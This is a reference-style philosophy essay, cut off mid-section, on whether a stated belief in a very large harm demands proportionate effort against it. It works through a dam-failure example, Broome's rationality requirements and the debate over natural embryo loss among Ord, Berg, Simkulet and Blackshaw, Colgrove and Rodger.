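# Does stated belief in a very large harm require proportionate effort against it?

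## What the question asks

An inconsistency argument is an argument that people's actions or priorities do not fit a belief they state. The everyday version is "you don't act as if you believed it". Critics often use it against people who say that some harm is enormous but put little effort into preventing it. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, this mismatch proves.

Suppose the council of a town below a dam announces that the dam has a 10% chance of failing this year and that a failure would kill 5,000 people. The council then allocates 1% of its budget to the dam. At the next public meeting, a resident tells the councillors that they don't act as if they believed their own announcement.

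A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, from 0 to 1, so the council's credence in a dam failure is 0.1. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a 0.1 probability of 5,000 deaths gives 500 expected deaths. In any year, either the dam holds and nobody dies or it fails and 5,000 people die, but the expected figure allows the risk to be compared with harms that happen every year, such as road deaths.

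### Three charges in one complaint

The resident may mean that the announcement is false. Perhaps the dam is in good repair, or only 300 people live in the path of the water. Evidence for this charge would include inspection reports, the failure record of dams of the same age and design, and a map of the flood zone. The budget is hardly evidence. It would count a little if the councillors had private knowledge of the dam and their spending reflected it, but an engineer's report would settle the matter much faster.

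The resident may instead mean that the councillors do not really believe what they announced. This is a claim about their minds, and it could be true even if their figure is right. Their spending is evidence of what they believe, but it has to be combined with a lot of other evidence. A councillor who fully believes the announcement might also believe that no builder could finish a repair within the year, that the national government has promised to pay, or that a cheap siren would get most people out in time. Blackshaw, Colgrove and Rodger (2021) defend opponents of abortion in *Where's the evidence for prolife hypocrisy?* by arguing that anyone who judges a person hypocritical about one belief must take that person's other beliefs into account.

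A person can also state a belief they don't hold without lying. Hershenov (2020), who prefers a different explanation, describes a view on which people who neglect a harm are unaware of their deepest moral commitments rather than hypocritical. On this view, it may take a thought experiment to reveal what they believe. The councillors might have repeated the engineers' figure for months without taking it in. What they say in private, whether they have bought houses below the dam, and what figures they use elsewhere would be better evidence of their beliefs than the budget. If the same council tells its insurer that the dam has a 99% chance of holding, its stated credences add up to 1.09 rather than 1, so it is either being dishonest or reasoning badly.

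Finally, the resident may mean that the councillors ought to do more, while accepting that the figure is right and that they believe it. To support this, the resident needs to know what extra money would achieve and what the town would give up to provide it. The resident also needs a moral premise about what a council owes to people in danger, which can't be learned from inspecting the dam or from knowing what the councillors believe.

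People who make the complaint rarely say which of these they mean. The difference matters because a resident who proves the estimate false loses the main reason for demanding more money. In *Prolife hypocrisy*, Colgrove, Blackshaw and Rodger (2021) find a common pattern in arguments that opponents of abortion are inconsistent. The critic specifies what a consistent opponent would do or believe, asserts that actual opponents fail to do or believe it, and concludes that they are inconsistent. They object, among other things, that critics who argue this way criticise groups of people without challenging the truth of what those people believe. The objection applies to the dam too, because showing that every councillor is inconsistent doesn't change the dam's chance of failing.

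### From a complaint to a refutation

A critic who wants to show that the belief itself is false needs a reductio, which is an argument that rejects a claim because it implies something that nobody can accept. For the dam it would have three lines:

1. If the dam has a 10% chance of failing this year and killing 5,000 people, the council ought to spend most of its budget on the dam.
2. It is not the case that the council ought to spend most of its budget on the dam.
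3. So the dam does not have a 10% chance of failing this year and killing 5,000 people.

The third line follows from the other two. None of the three lines includes what the council spends, so the argument would be no better or worse against a council that spent half its money on the dam.

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reductio ad Absurdum*, Nicholas Rescher sorts reductio arguments by the kind of consequence they lead to: a self-contradiction, a falsehood, or something merely implausible. Logicians and mathematicians usually have contradiction in mind. Rescher's example is division by zero. If a nonzero number x divided by 0 were some definite quantity Q, then x would equal 0 times Q, which is 0, contradicting the assumption that x is not 0.

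The dam argument is less decisive. The idea that the council ought to spend most of its budget on the dam contradicts nothing; it only strikes people as wrong. The argument is therefore no stronger than line 2, and someone who trusts the engineers more than line 2 can accept line 1 and conclude that the council ought to spend most of its budget on the dam after all. That seems the sensible reply when the claim is about concrete and water, since an opinion about budgets is poor evidence about concrete. A reductio of this looser kind has better prospects against a moral claim, such as the claim that the council owes the people below the dam the same protection as everyone else. Judgements about what someone ought to do in a particular case are a large part of the evidence anyone has for or against moral claims.

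A refutation also depends on the critic's other premises. Rescher gives a schema in which A implies B, B implies C, C implies D, and D is false. Anyone who keeps all those premises has to give up A. For the dam, the premises would be that the estimate implies 500 expected deaths, that 500 expected deaths make the dam the worst danger in town, that the worst danger in town ought to take most of the budget, and that the dam ought not to take most of the budget. The first premise is arithmetic, but the third is a principle about spending, which a defender of the estimate can reject without giving up the estimate.

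A reductio can also target the principle itself, because the method works against rules and practices as well as beliefs. Rescher imagines a will that leaves a man's sister any three valuables from his estate and leaves his daughter the rest. The sister picks the house, a bracelet and a necklace. Rescher expects a judge to refuse her, because the same reading of the will would have let her take the house, the bank account and the family business, leaving the daughter almost nothing. A critic could test the rule "always fund the worst danger first" in the same way, by looking for a town where following it would be absurd.

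### Consistency from either end

Suppose now that the resident argues only that the council's belief and conduct are inconsistent, and makes no claim about the dam. If the resident is right, the council has to change something, but it does not necessarily have to spend more.

Much of the work on this point comes from the philosopher John Broome. His *Normative requirements* argues that correct reasoning follows what he calls normative requirements, and that philosophers have made mistakes by confusing these with reasons. His later paper *Requirements* (2007) reserves the term "normative requirement" for a requirement that is itself a reason to act. It also shows how easily ordinary language misleads people about what a requirement covers. For example, people say that if you jump from a plane, your survival requires a parachute. The requirement covers the whole conditional, "if you jump, have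 a parachute", so you can satisfy it either by having a parachute or by not jumping.

The same ambiguity affects beliefs and intentions. Broome (2007) states the relevant rule exactly in *Is rationality normative?*. Rationality requires of a person that, if she believes she ought to do something, and believes she will do it if and only if she intends to, then she intends to do it. As with the parachute, the requirement covers the whole if-then statement, not the intention alone. He calls this principle "enkrasia" in *Reasons and rationality* and counts it as one of many requirements of rationality.

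The principle starts from a belief about what one ought to do, but the council has announced only a belief about a dam. That belief conflicts with a small budget only if the councillors also believe that a danger of this size obliges them to spend more. If they do, they can resolve the conflict by deciding to raise the spending, giving up the view that they are obliged to, or giving up the estimate.

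Philosophers disagree about whether all such ways of resolving the conflict are equally acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life but does not intend to. On a "narrow-scope" reading of the requirement, Ava can comply only by forming the intention. On a "wide-scope" reading, which Broome defends, she can also comply by dropping the belief, which is obviously better. Defenders of the narrow reading reply that forming an intention because one believes one ought to act looks like good reasoning, while dropping a moral belief merely because one doesn't intend to live up to it looks like an excuse. Several defenders of the wide reading accept that difference and explain it by separate rules about which attitudes a person may base on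 which.

Both sides have a point about the dam. The council could make its belief fit its conduct by cutting its estimate to 0.1%, but this would be reasonable only if it had evidence for the lower figure, such as a fresh inspection, and not if it simply did not want to pay. Philosophers accordingly separate structural rationality, which is whether someone's attitudes fit each other, from substantive rationality, which is whether the person responds properly to reasons and evidence. Observers can agree that someone's attitudes conflict while disagreeing about which of them are correct. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would tell him to drop different beliefs, but they can agree that he cannot sensibly hold both.

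The wide reading may also leave less choice than it appears to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes someone who intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Under the wide reading, he can comply by revising the intention or the belief, or by intending the killing. But if he can't change either of the first two, he can comply only by intending the killing. A council whose inspectors report the same 10% estimate every year is in a milder version of that position. It can't honestly abandon the estimate, so it must change its spending or its view of what it owes.

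A further question is whether anyone has a reason to be coherent. Broome examines several arguments that the requirements of rationality give people reasons and finds none of them satisfactory. He calls himself agnostic but admits to leaning towards the view that the requirements do give reasons. This gives the resident a reason not to rest the whole case on the council's inconsistency. If the council ought to repair the dam, the danger to the 5,000 people living below it is a better reason than the councillors' own coherence.

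### What "proportionate" could mean

The resident might rephrase the complaint as 1% being far out of proportion to the danger. Suppose the other dangers the council could reduce, such as bad junctions and house fires, are together expected to cause 25 deaths a year.

On the strictest reading, effort is proportionate when it matches the ratio of the harms. The dam accounts for 500 expected deaths and everything else for 25, so the council should spend 20 dollars on the dam for every dollar it spends on the rest. The council may already be doing this, even though it spends only 1% of its budget on the dam. Most of the budget may go to schools, refuse collection and salaries, and if 0.05% goes to junctions and fires, the ratio is already 20 to 1. This reading determines how the council should divide its safety money, but not how much it should spend on safety overall.

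People who speak of proportion sometimes mean a ranking, in which the largest harm gets as much effort as can be used against it before smaller ones get any. The philosopher Toby Ord (2008), in *The scourge*, draws a conclusion of this sort about natural embryo loss, the death of an embryo or fetus without outside intervention. He argues that anyone who gives embryos the moral status of adult humans must count it among the greatest problems of our time and do "almost everything in our power" to prevent it. The council fails badly by that standard, and would still fail if it spent ten times as much on the dam.

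On the weakest reading, the belief requires only some effort. Colgrove and colleagues report the charge that opponents of abortion "do too little" about spontaneous abortion (natural embryo loss). The charge doesn't specify an amount, so at its weakest it could mean only that people who do nothing should do something. The council has already met that demand with its 1%.

All three readings depend on which harm the effort is supposed to match. Suppose that 450 of the 500 expected deaths come from ageing concrete and 50 from a quarry company that blasts too close to the dam. The 500 deaths are the aggregate harm, the total harm of a given kind from all causes. A councillor who campaigns only to stop the blasting has a focused aim, a goal that covers only part of that total. Her effort may be large relative to the 50 deaths but tiny relative to the 500, so a critic who calls it disproportionate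 has to explain why it should match the larger number.

Philosophers have debated such cases most fully in relation to natural embryo loss, and have applied the same reasoning to global poverty and the suffering of wild animals. In a more recent dispute, critics of AI companies compare what the companies' leaders say about the risk of catastrophe with what the companies spend on safety.

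## The argument that the belief commits one to act: natural embryo loss

Many opponents of abortion, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and embryonic stem cell research believe that a human embryo has the same moral status as an adult from conception. Medical researchers have estimated that about half of all embryos, or more, die of natural causes before birth. In *The scourge*, Ord argues that anyone who accepts both the belief and the estimate must treat natural embryo loss as an emergency. The philosophers Amy Berg and William Simkulet have since used natural embryo loss to challenge the priorities of people who oppose abortion.

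### The imagined disease

Ord begins with a story about a new disease, the Scourge. It kills more than 200 million people a year, in rich and poor countries alike, on top of the 55 million who already died each year from all causes. It has no symptoms, kills most of its victims within a few weeks, and strikes only the very young. Life expectancy in the West falls from 78 years to 29. In the story, society has an overwhelming obligation to fight the disease, and other projects have to wait while a major international effort begins. Secular Pro-Life, a group that opposes abortion on non-religious grounds, quotes these opening paragraphs in its critical reply, *Pro-Choice Thought Experiment*.

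Ord then argues that people who give embryos full moral status already live with the Scourge. The blog post *spontaneous abortions and false beliefs* (2008) quotes his argument, which has three steps:

1. An embryo has the same moral status as an adult human. Ord calls this "the Claim".
2. Natural embryo loss kills more than 60% of all people.
3. So natural embryo loss ranks among humanity's gravest problems, and "we must do our utmost" to find ways of preventing it, even if other urgent causes lose out. Ord calls this "the Conclusion".

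Ord labels the second step a biological fact, but it is only partly biological. The medical studies count dead embryos, and describing those embryos as dead people assumes the Claim.

Readers meet the story first, so they decide what a disease of this size would demand before they learn what it stands for. Anyone who accepts the Claim but not the Conclusion must then find a morally relevant difference between the two cases. One obvious difference is that the Scourge is new, while embryos have always died. Ord answers that cancer has also existed since the earliest days and is no less bad for that. Wilcox (2013), in *The Scourge Strikes Back*, accepts this answer but opposes Ord on almost everything else.

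Wilcox draws a different contrast, arguing that the Scourge would threaten humanity's survival while natural embryo loss does not. He concludes that people can reasonably want to save more embryos without bringing the whole world to a halt. He is right that a sudden plague among children would bring dangers that natural embryo loss doesn't, since humanity has grown to its present size despite embryo loss. But those dangers fall on the survivors, whereas the Claim concerns what people owe to the victims. Cancer doesn't threaten humanity's survival either, and few people would consider that a reason to neglect it. Wilcox's contrast may reduce the demand to something more ordinary than "put everything on hold," but the demand would still be very large.

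Another reply is that full moral status protects embryos from being harmed but gives them no right to be saved. Secular Pro-Life (2013) reports Ord's answer that nobody would then have to save a drowning child or help the victims of a natural disaster. This answer works against anyone who thinks adults and children have a right to be rescued, because the Claim gives embryos the same status. Ord's examples don't settle how much anyone must do to rescue strangers.

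### How many embryos die

According to Blackshaw and Rodger (2019), in *The Problem of Spontaneous Abortion*, Ord puts the loss at 56% of embryos by six weeks and 63% by term, and notes that the lowest estimate is 45%. If 63% of embryos die, the 133 million babies born each year are the surviving 37% of about 359 million embryos, so about 226 million die each year. Because these early deaths add almost nothing to the average lifespan, a life expectancy of 78 years at birth becomes 0.37 × 78, or about 29 years, from conception.

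The evidence for these rates is weakest for the first week, when many of the deaths are thought to happen. According to Ord, half of all embryos die before implantation, when an embryo attaches to the wall of the womb. Wilcox objects that the studies behind this figure are from the 1960s and 1970s, and that medicine has advanced since. The studies' methods matter more than their age, because doctors can't treat an embryo that nobody knows exists.

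Researchers detect early pregnancy by testing for hCG, a hormone that the embryo starts to produce at implantation, six or seven days after conception at the earliest. Blackshaw and Rodger explain that most estimates of earlier losses come from IVF, which may not resemble natural conception. The main evidence from natural conception is a set of 34 early embryos that Hertig and his colleagues collected over fifteen years, starting in 1938, from women undergoing gynaecological surgery.

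The Cambridge physiologist Gavin Jarvis has since revised estimates of the loss rate. In *Early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* (2017), he lists published estimates of total loss that run from 46% to 90%, and finds some implausible. If 90% of embryos died, a couple's chance of starting a successful pregnancy in any one month could be no higher than 10%, even if every other step of reproduction worked perfectly. In *Estimating limits for natural human embryo mortality* (2016), he reanalysed three studies that tested women daily for hCG while they tried to conceive. Some of the women were less fertile than others, which biased any estimate that treated them as a single group.

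Jarvis estimates that 10–40% of embryos are lost before implantation and 40–60% between fertilisation and birth, and he repeats these ranges in *Misjudging early embryo mortality in natural human reproduction* (2020). He contrasts them with a 2002 court judgment on the morning-after pill, in which Mr Justice Munby stated that not much more than 25% of fertilised eggs reach implantation. Jarvis's range for loss before implantation implies that 60–90% do.

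Ord's 63% is therefore slightly above the top of the revised range. The table below shows his calculation repeated for the whole range. It assumes 133 million births and 55 million deaths after birth each year, and leaves out induced abortions.

| Loss rate | Embryo deaths a year | Share of all deaths | Life expectancy from conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Jarvis, low end) | 89 million | 62% | 47 years |
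| 50% (midpoint) | 133 million | 71% | 39 years |
| 60% (Jarvis, high end) | 200 million | 78% | 31 years |
| 63% (Ord) | 226 million | 80% | 29 years |

The revision could cut the number of deaths by more than half. Even so, if embryos are people, more people die each year from natural embryo loss than from all causes after birth combined. Induced abortions would then count as deaths too, and Blackshaw and Rodger report about 56 million of them a year. Adding these brings deaths from all other causes to about 111 million, above the low end of the range but below the midpoint. Losses in which no embryo ever formed must also be subtracted. Blackshaw and Rodger put these at perhaps a third of all losses, which reduces Ord's 226 million to 151 million. The same deduction at the low end of Jarvis's range leaves about 59 million, close to the number of people who die each year after birth.

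Several commentators on *The scourge* objected that Ord exaggerates what his opponents believe, attributing to them views such as that losing a human life is equally bad at every stage, or that people must prolong life at all costs. In his reply, Ord denies assuming either. He needs his opponents to believe only that an embryo's death is roughly comparable in badness to an adult's, because by his count about 30 times as many embryos die as people die of cancer (226 million against 7.6 million). At that ratio, even if each embryo's death were only a tenth as bad as a death from cancer, the total would be three times as bad.

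With a lower count of 59 million embryo deaths, the ratio to cancer deaths is about 8 rather than 30, so the same discount would rank natural embryo loss slightly below cancer. Ord adds that if many defenders of full moral status do think an embryo's death is much less bad than an adult's, they owe it to their readers to say so more clearly.

### A refutation and a remark

Ord argues that anyone who holds the Claim must accept the Conclusion, which he calls "unexpected and unwelcome". Since he finds the Conclusion unacceptable, he infers that the Claim is false. *spontaneous abortions and false beliefs* accepts this reductio and compares it to a fire in a fertility clinic, where a rescuer can carry out either a child or a tray of frozen embryos, and most people would save the child.

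The comparison helps to show that the reductio depends little on medical data. In the discussion below the post, its author says that the argument would work just as well if the mass death of embryos were imaginary, and that its being real only makes the argument more vivid. On this view, the argument depends only on the judgement that the death of a great many embryos would not be a catastrophe on the scale of the death of as many adults. If that is right, Jarvis's revision does not weaken the refutation and affects only how much work people who accept the Conclusion would have to do.

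Someone can accept the Conclusion instead. In a passage quoted in Cold Button Issues' *Toby Ord's The Scourge, Reviewed*, Ord predicts that this belief would compel such people "to fervent action" and alienate them from much of the public. Even if he is right, that does not show the belief is false. Blackshaw and Rodger reply that many opponents of abortion already count induced abortion among humanity's most serious problems, and so would not find it absurd to add natural embryo loss. The reductio is therefore likely to persuade people who are undecided about the Claim more than people who are committed to it.

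Near the end of his paper, Ord infers from the Claim's defenders' lack of curiosity about natural embryo loss that "few people really believe that full moral status begins at conception". If they did, he would expect heated discussion in the journals or in the Church. Like the resident's suspicion that the councillors don't believe their own announcement about the dam, this remark is about whether people believe what they say, whereas the reductio is meant to show that what they say is wrong.

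As with the dam, Ord's remark and the reductio also rest on different evidence. If every church that accepts the Claim put most of its income into research on natural embryo loss, Ord's remark would look mistaken, but the reductio would be as strong as before.

The evidence for the remark is also weaker than the evidence Ord offers for his loss rates. Many people who hold the Claim may never have seen the figures, so they could be silent without being insincere. Pro-life philosophers have since written a good deal on the subject, as Blackshaw and Rodger point out, although much of it was in response to Ord. Cold Button Issues treats the remark and the reductio as one argument, presenting Ord's case as "people barely care about this, so embryos matter little or none", and then parodies it with examples about global poverty and animals. The parody applies much better to the remark than to the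 reductio.

Some writers use the same death rates to argue that creatures that die in such numbers can't be persons. Public Discourse, defending the pro-life view, separates this argument from the argument that natural embryo loss would call for a massive increase in aid. Several philosophers have answered the first argument by pointing to places where half of all infants once died, which did not make infants any less human. This is a good answer, but it doesn't apply to Ord's argument, because he never infers an embryo's status from its chance of survival. He also doesn't claim that natural deaths make it permissible to kill embryos, although Secular Pro-Life spends much of its reply arguing against that claim.

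### From Fleck and Murphy to Berg

Philosophers were discussing natural embryo loss well before Ord. The earliest such argument that Simkulet (2021) lists in *The Moral Significance of Abortion Inconsistency Arguments* is Leonard Fleck's "Abortion, deformed fetuses, and the Omega pill" from 1979. In *The moral significance of spontaneous abortion*, Murphy (1985) argued that natural embryo deaths have no moral relevance for strict supporters of abortion, and that their high number does not in itself justify inducing an abortion. He then turned to the difficulty these deaths create for strict opponents.

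Berg (2017), in *Abortion and Miscarriage*, addresses people who oppose abortion because they believe that a fetus is a person from conception. She cites a poll in which 52% of Americans said that life begins at conception. She focuses less on whether the Claim is true than on the politics of people who hold it. She learned of Ord's paper only after drafting her own.

Berg compares miscarriage, her term for natural loss at any stage, with real diseases rather than an imagined one like Ord's. Heart disease kills one in four Americans, cancer nearly as many, and strokes about one in twenty. She reports estimates that between 22% and 89% of pregnancies end in miscarriage, and concludes that miscarriage is almost certainly deadlier than any of the three diseases and possibly deadlier than all of them together. She also notes that counting the unborn as people would lower every other cause's share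 of deaths. If half of all people died before birth, heart disease would kill one in eight rather than one in four.

Both ends of her range are unreliable. Blackshaw and Rodger traced the 22% to a study that counted only losses around two weeks after conception, and the 89% to a study with 11 participants. Her comparison still holds at the low end of Jarvis's range, where 40% of all people would die before birth and heart disease, cancer and strokes together would kill at most about a third.

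According to Berg, people who believed this would call for a huge increase in medical research on the causes and prevention of miscarriage. Since research money is limited, they would have to ask for some of it to be moved from research on heart disease, cancer and flu. They would also treat miscarriage as a political issue. About a fifth of American voters say they will vote only for a pro-life candidate, and on Berg's view such voters should also refuse to support anyone who has no policy on miscarriage. They should hold rallies to raise money for research, and encourage sexually active women to watch their bodies closely for the earliest signs of pregnancy.

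Berg argues that if fetuses are persons, opponents of abortion should be "perhaps primarily" opponents of miscarriage, and would have to scale back their campaign against abortion. By her conservative estimate, miscarriage ends one and a half to two times as many pregnancies as abortion does. She also thinks that progress against miscarriage would be easier politically, because no organised movement favours it, while most Americans want abortion to stay legal in at least some circumstances.

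Berg concludes that people who say fetuses are persons from conception face a dilemma, but she states its second half in two ways. In her summary, they should either seek a large shift in political and medical priorities or give up the view. In the body of the paper, the alternative to changing their priorities is to accept that they do not treat fetuses as persons. Accepting this would mean admitting that they were wrong to think they held the view, which is different from giving it up. Berg's evidence about public campaigns and research funding is relevant to whether they hold the view, but much less to whether they should give it up.

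### Simkulet's dilemma

In *Cursed lamp* (2017), an early version of the argument, Simkulet put the share of human fetuses that die naturally at about 60%. He called opponents of abortion who ignore these deaths "intellectually dishonest" and their behaviour monstrous. In the later paper, which is milder and more precise, he argues that opponents of abortion must either do more to prevent fetal death or withdraw their opposition to induced abortion.

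Simkulet argues that if fetuses matter, their deaths are tragic whatever the cause, and widespread indifference to most of those deaths needs an explanation. He does not assume that all fetal deaths are equally bad. Someone could consider induced abortion the more urgent problem and still owe something to the embryos that die naturally. This might include support for public education, better access to health care, gene therapy, or research into ectogenesis (growing a fetus outside the body). He points to the COVID-19 pandemic as proof that societies can change their priorities on a very large scale when they think enough lives are at stake.

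His best argument concerns what a ban on abortion already presupposes. He borrows a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake to find that music lovers have connected your circulation to that of an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argues that you may disconnect yourself, because the violinist's right to life doesn't include a right to use your body.

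Simkulet infers that anyone who wants the law to prevent women from ending pregnancies must believe that a fetus has a right to assistance, not just a right not to be killed. People who believe this can hardly say that embryos dying of natural causes have no claim on anyone's help. His critics deny that opposing abortion requires any such belief. The argument also does not apply to people who think abortion is wrong but should be legal, as Simkulet acknowledges.

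Simkulet gives several reasons for not choosing between the two halves of the dilemma. He compares his method to Socrates' practice of showing people that their beliefs conflicted and leaving them to reconsider. If two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction alone isn't enough to tell which. He also thinks the result matters however people resolve the conflict. Opponents of abortion who respond by working to save embryos have learned something important and have made the world better by their own standards. Simkulet concedes that Ord and Berg may suspect their opponents of not really believing that fetuses are persons, but his own argument doesn't depend on that suspicion.

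This restraint is sensible and fits Broome's point that a conflict between attitudes does not settle which of them should change. But as with the council, the conflict also depends on a belief about how much effort deaths on this scale require, and a person could revise that belief instead of taking either of the two options.

Someone who gives up the Claim can still oppose abortion. *spontaneous abortions and false beliefs*, which rejects the Claim, compares abortion to lying. People acquire false beliefs by accident all the time and nobody treats it as a crisis, yet lying may be seriously wrong because it is disrespectful. Someone could similarly oppose abortion as disrespectful to human life without thinking that an embryo's death is bad in itself. The author calls this the strongest position an opponent of abortion could reasonably hold, but a moderate one that could hardly support a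 legal ban. It is also consistent with little concern about natural embryo loss.

### Size, cost and tractability

Ord, Berg and Simkulet use the argument for different purposes, but all three infer a demand for effort from the number of deaths. They assume that the size of a harm determines how much effort people should make against it. This premise needs qualification. Old age kills a great many people, but how much anyone should do about it depends partly on whether anything would help.

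Tractability is the share of a harm that a given amount of effort would prevent. Suppose an extra $100 million for cancer research would prevent 0.1% of the 7.6 million cancer deaths in a year, which is 7,600 deaths. The same money spent on natural embryo loss would prevent as many deaths if it reduced Ord's 226 million by about 0.003%. The required success rate is 30 times lower because the harm is larger. But if $100 million could not achieve that reduction, someone who valued embryos and adults equally should give the money to cancer research.

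Ord accepts this condition when he writes that his figures would require urgent action "if such action is possible". He thinks some action is possible, since people could fairly easily reduce causes such as drinking, smoking and poor nutrition during pregnancy. Berg requires only that ending miscarriage be a remote possibility. She admits that some chromosomal abnormalities, the largest group of causes, may be untreatable, but holds that even a remote possibility means her opponents should be lobbying for research. She cites ACT UP activists, who in the late 1980s staged a "die-in" in a New York cathedral and shut down the US Food and Drug Administration for a day. The agency changed how it approved AIDS drugs, some companies lowered their prices, and within a couple of decades AIDS had become fairly manageable.

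AIDS shows that a disease can look hopeless shortly before it becomes treatable. But AIDS is caused by a single virus, while natural embryo loss has many causes and mostly happens before a woman knows she is pregnant. Simkulet answers that one remedy can work against many causes, as aspirin does for many kinds of pain. That may be true, but nobody has such a remedy yet, and Blackshaw and Rodger argue that most of these deaths are not currently preventable. A remote chance of success is a good reason to fund some research into a very large and neglected harm, but a much weaker reason to take money from heart disease, where the patients who would lose treatment are easier to identify than the embryos who would gain.

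Trying to prevent embryo loss would impose other burdens that a count of deaths does not include. Berg's proposal that women monitor themselves for signs of pregnancy would burden millions of people, most of whom would not be pregnant. One reader who commented on Wilcox's article made the general point that research uses resources that might save more lives elsewhere.

The strength of the reductio also depends on how tractable embryo loss is. If doctors could save most embryos at a reasonable price, the Claim would require an enormous campaign, which many people would find absurd. If doctors can save very few, doing "our utmost" might require little more than a research programme and some public health advice, which is not absurd. A critic would then have to rely on the judgement that the deaths are no great tragedy even when nobody can prevent them, and people who accept the Claim have no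 obvious reason to agree.

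## The reply that a narrower aim can be consistent

In *Why inconsistency arguments fail*, Blackshaw, Colgrove and Rodger (2022) defend people who oppose abortion but do little about natural embryo loss by comparing them to doctors who specialize. Most doctors believe that all their patients' lives matter equally, yet some spend their careers treating chronic pain rather than cancer or heart disease, and few people would accuse them of not caring about cancer patients. Blackshaw and his colleagues argue that these opponents of abortion also have a focused aim, because induced abortion is only one part of the total harm of death before birth.

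The defence has to show only that someone can consistently believe embryos have full moral status and still put most of their effort into opposing abortion. It doesn't have to show that induced abortion is the world's worst problem, or that natural embryo loss is unimportant. The comparison with doctors makes this modest claim plausible, although pain specialists can ignore cancer with a clear conscience partly because other doctors treat it. Blackshaw and Rodger argue that other people are working on miscarriage too, and quote Jeve and Davies (2014), who call recurrent miscarriage one of the most widely researched areas in medicine. But that research aims to help women who miscarry repeatedly and to improve IVF, whereas most embryos that die do so before anyone knows they exist.

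### Other beliefs, other actions and hypocrisy

The core of the defence is a set of three objections from *Prolife hypocrisy*:

1. A critic can't work out what people should do from one of their beliefs, because their other beliefs may explain their priorities.
2. People can act on the same belief in different ways, so failing to do what the critic has in mind proves little.
3. Even if opponents of abortion are hypocrites, what they believe may still be true.

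The paper also argues that critics overgeneralise about a very varied group of people. This is a fair objection to sweeping remarks about "pro-lifers", but Ord and Berg address only people who believe that embryos are persons from conception.

Colgrove and his co-authors illustrate the objection about other beliefs with someone who opposes both abortion and universal healthcare. That person can reject a plan to reduce miscarriage through universal healthcare without valuing embryos any less. Simkulet answers that a few such examples are not enough, because opponents of abortion would need beliefs that justify how little they do overall. He doubts that any coherent set of beliefs would require so much from pregnant women and so little from everyone else.

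In their rejoinder, *Inconsistency arguments still do not matter*, Blackshaw, Colgrove and Rodger (2021) suggest a much simpler belief, that induced abortion is a more important priority. If opponents of abortion sincerely believe this, they are acting consistently, whether or not the belief is correct. In a blog post, Blackshaw and colleagues call this kind of justification "incredibly easy".

Critics ask why opponents of abortion rank it so far above natural embryo loss. Answering that they consider it more important only repeats the ranking. Opponents have a better reply when they argue that induced abortion is the leading preventable cause of human death, because other people can check that claim.

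In their rejoinder, Blackshaw and colleagues also dispute Simkulet's view that supporters of a ban on abortion must believe in a right to assistance. They know of no opponent of abortion who thinks that people have a right to whatever they need to survive, since a dying patient has no right to take an organ from an unwilling donor. They add that a fetus might have a right to use its mother's body even without such a general right. However, they accept that people have obligations to those they can save. For anyone who counts embryos as people, those obligations would extend to embryos, so Simkulet can make much the same demand without appealing to a right.

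The objection about other actions arose partly from a dispute about frozen embryos left over from IVF. Critics say that people who consider these embryos persons should adopt them, which means women should carry them to term. Colgrove and his co-authors reply that these people might instead lobby to change IVF laws or public opinion. Simkulet responds with a story about Jack, who has a spare sandwich and is in a room with a starving child. When a caller asks him to give the child the sandwich, Jack says he will do even better by raising awareness. He posts pictures of the child online, sets up a donation page, and narrates as the child slowly dies. Jack has acted on his belief that child hunger is bad, but he has not fed the child, which he clearly had to do and could have done while also raising awareness.

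Blackshaw and colleagues reply that opponents of abortion are not in Jack's position. In their version of the case, Jack is surrounded by 100 children. Some need food, others need medical care, and others need protection from a killer. He can save only one, so he gives his sandwich to the nearest starving child. A critic who said Jack didn't care about the other 99 would be wrong.

Simkulet objects that this version assumes Jack is already saving as many children as he can, which the critics deny. If a visitor offered to show Jack how to save three children with the same resources, he ought to listen. Simkulet also imagines a Jack who says he sees 100 needy children when there are 300 in the room. Nobody should take this Jack's word that he is doing all he can.

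Both stories are simpler than the choice campaigners face. With one child and one sandwich, no other need competes for the food, and with 100 children and one sandwich, nothing is left for a second child. A campaigning organisation can divide its money and time, so it could spend nine-tenths on abortion and a tenth on something else. The story of the 100 children does show that leaving many people unhelped doesn't by itself prove indifference, but it doesn't show that the campaigners have chosen well. Blackshaw and colleagues have Jack choose the child only because that child was nearest.

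In the last case, Simkulet turns the objection against opponents of abortion. Jacqueline is pregnant and becomes convinced that embryos are persons. She campaigns tirelessly to persuade others, but her doctor warns that the strain may endanger her pregnancy. She ends the pregnancy so that she can keep campaigning, reasoning that this may do more good overall. If it were always enough to act on a belief in some way, opponents of abortion could not criticise her.

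Blackshaw and colleagues could reply that Jacqueline may not kill one person as a means of helping others. But that reply relies on a moral rule about killing, not on the variety of ways people can act on a belief. In their 2022 paper, they sensibly concede that an alternative action counts only if it meets the obligation the belief creates, so someone has to examine each alternative before the objection can succeed.

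The hypocrisy objection is right that failing to act on a belief doesn't show the belief is false, as the dam example showed. Simkulet answers that he is pointing out a conflict between beliefs, not attacking anyone's character. He is also right, but the conflict doesn't show which belief is false.

*Prolife hypocrisy* goes further and claims that inconsistency arguments would "hardly matter" even if they succeeded. Blackshaw, who co-wrote it, gives a reason to doubt this in *Are prolifers hypocritical?* (2020), writing that such arguments have helped opponents of abortion think through their beliefs, and that "if we are being hypocritical in certain ways, we want to know it". The reply that hypocrisy doesn't make a belief false can defend the belief that embryos are persons, but it can't defend the narrower aim, because a hypocrite with true beliefs still ought to behave differently.

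### What medicine can prevent

Much of the defence depends on the claim that most natural embryo losses are not preventable. In *Miscarriage is Not a Cause of Death*, Colgrove objects to Berg's comparison of miscarriage with heart disease, cancer and strokes, arguing that miscarriage is an outcome with many causes. Blackshaw and Rodger liken Berg's and Ord's approach to comparing road deaths with deaths from all natural causes combined and calling the second total overwhelming.

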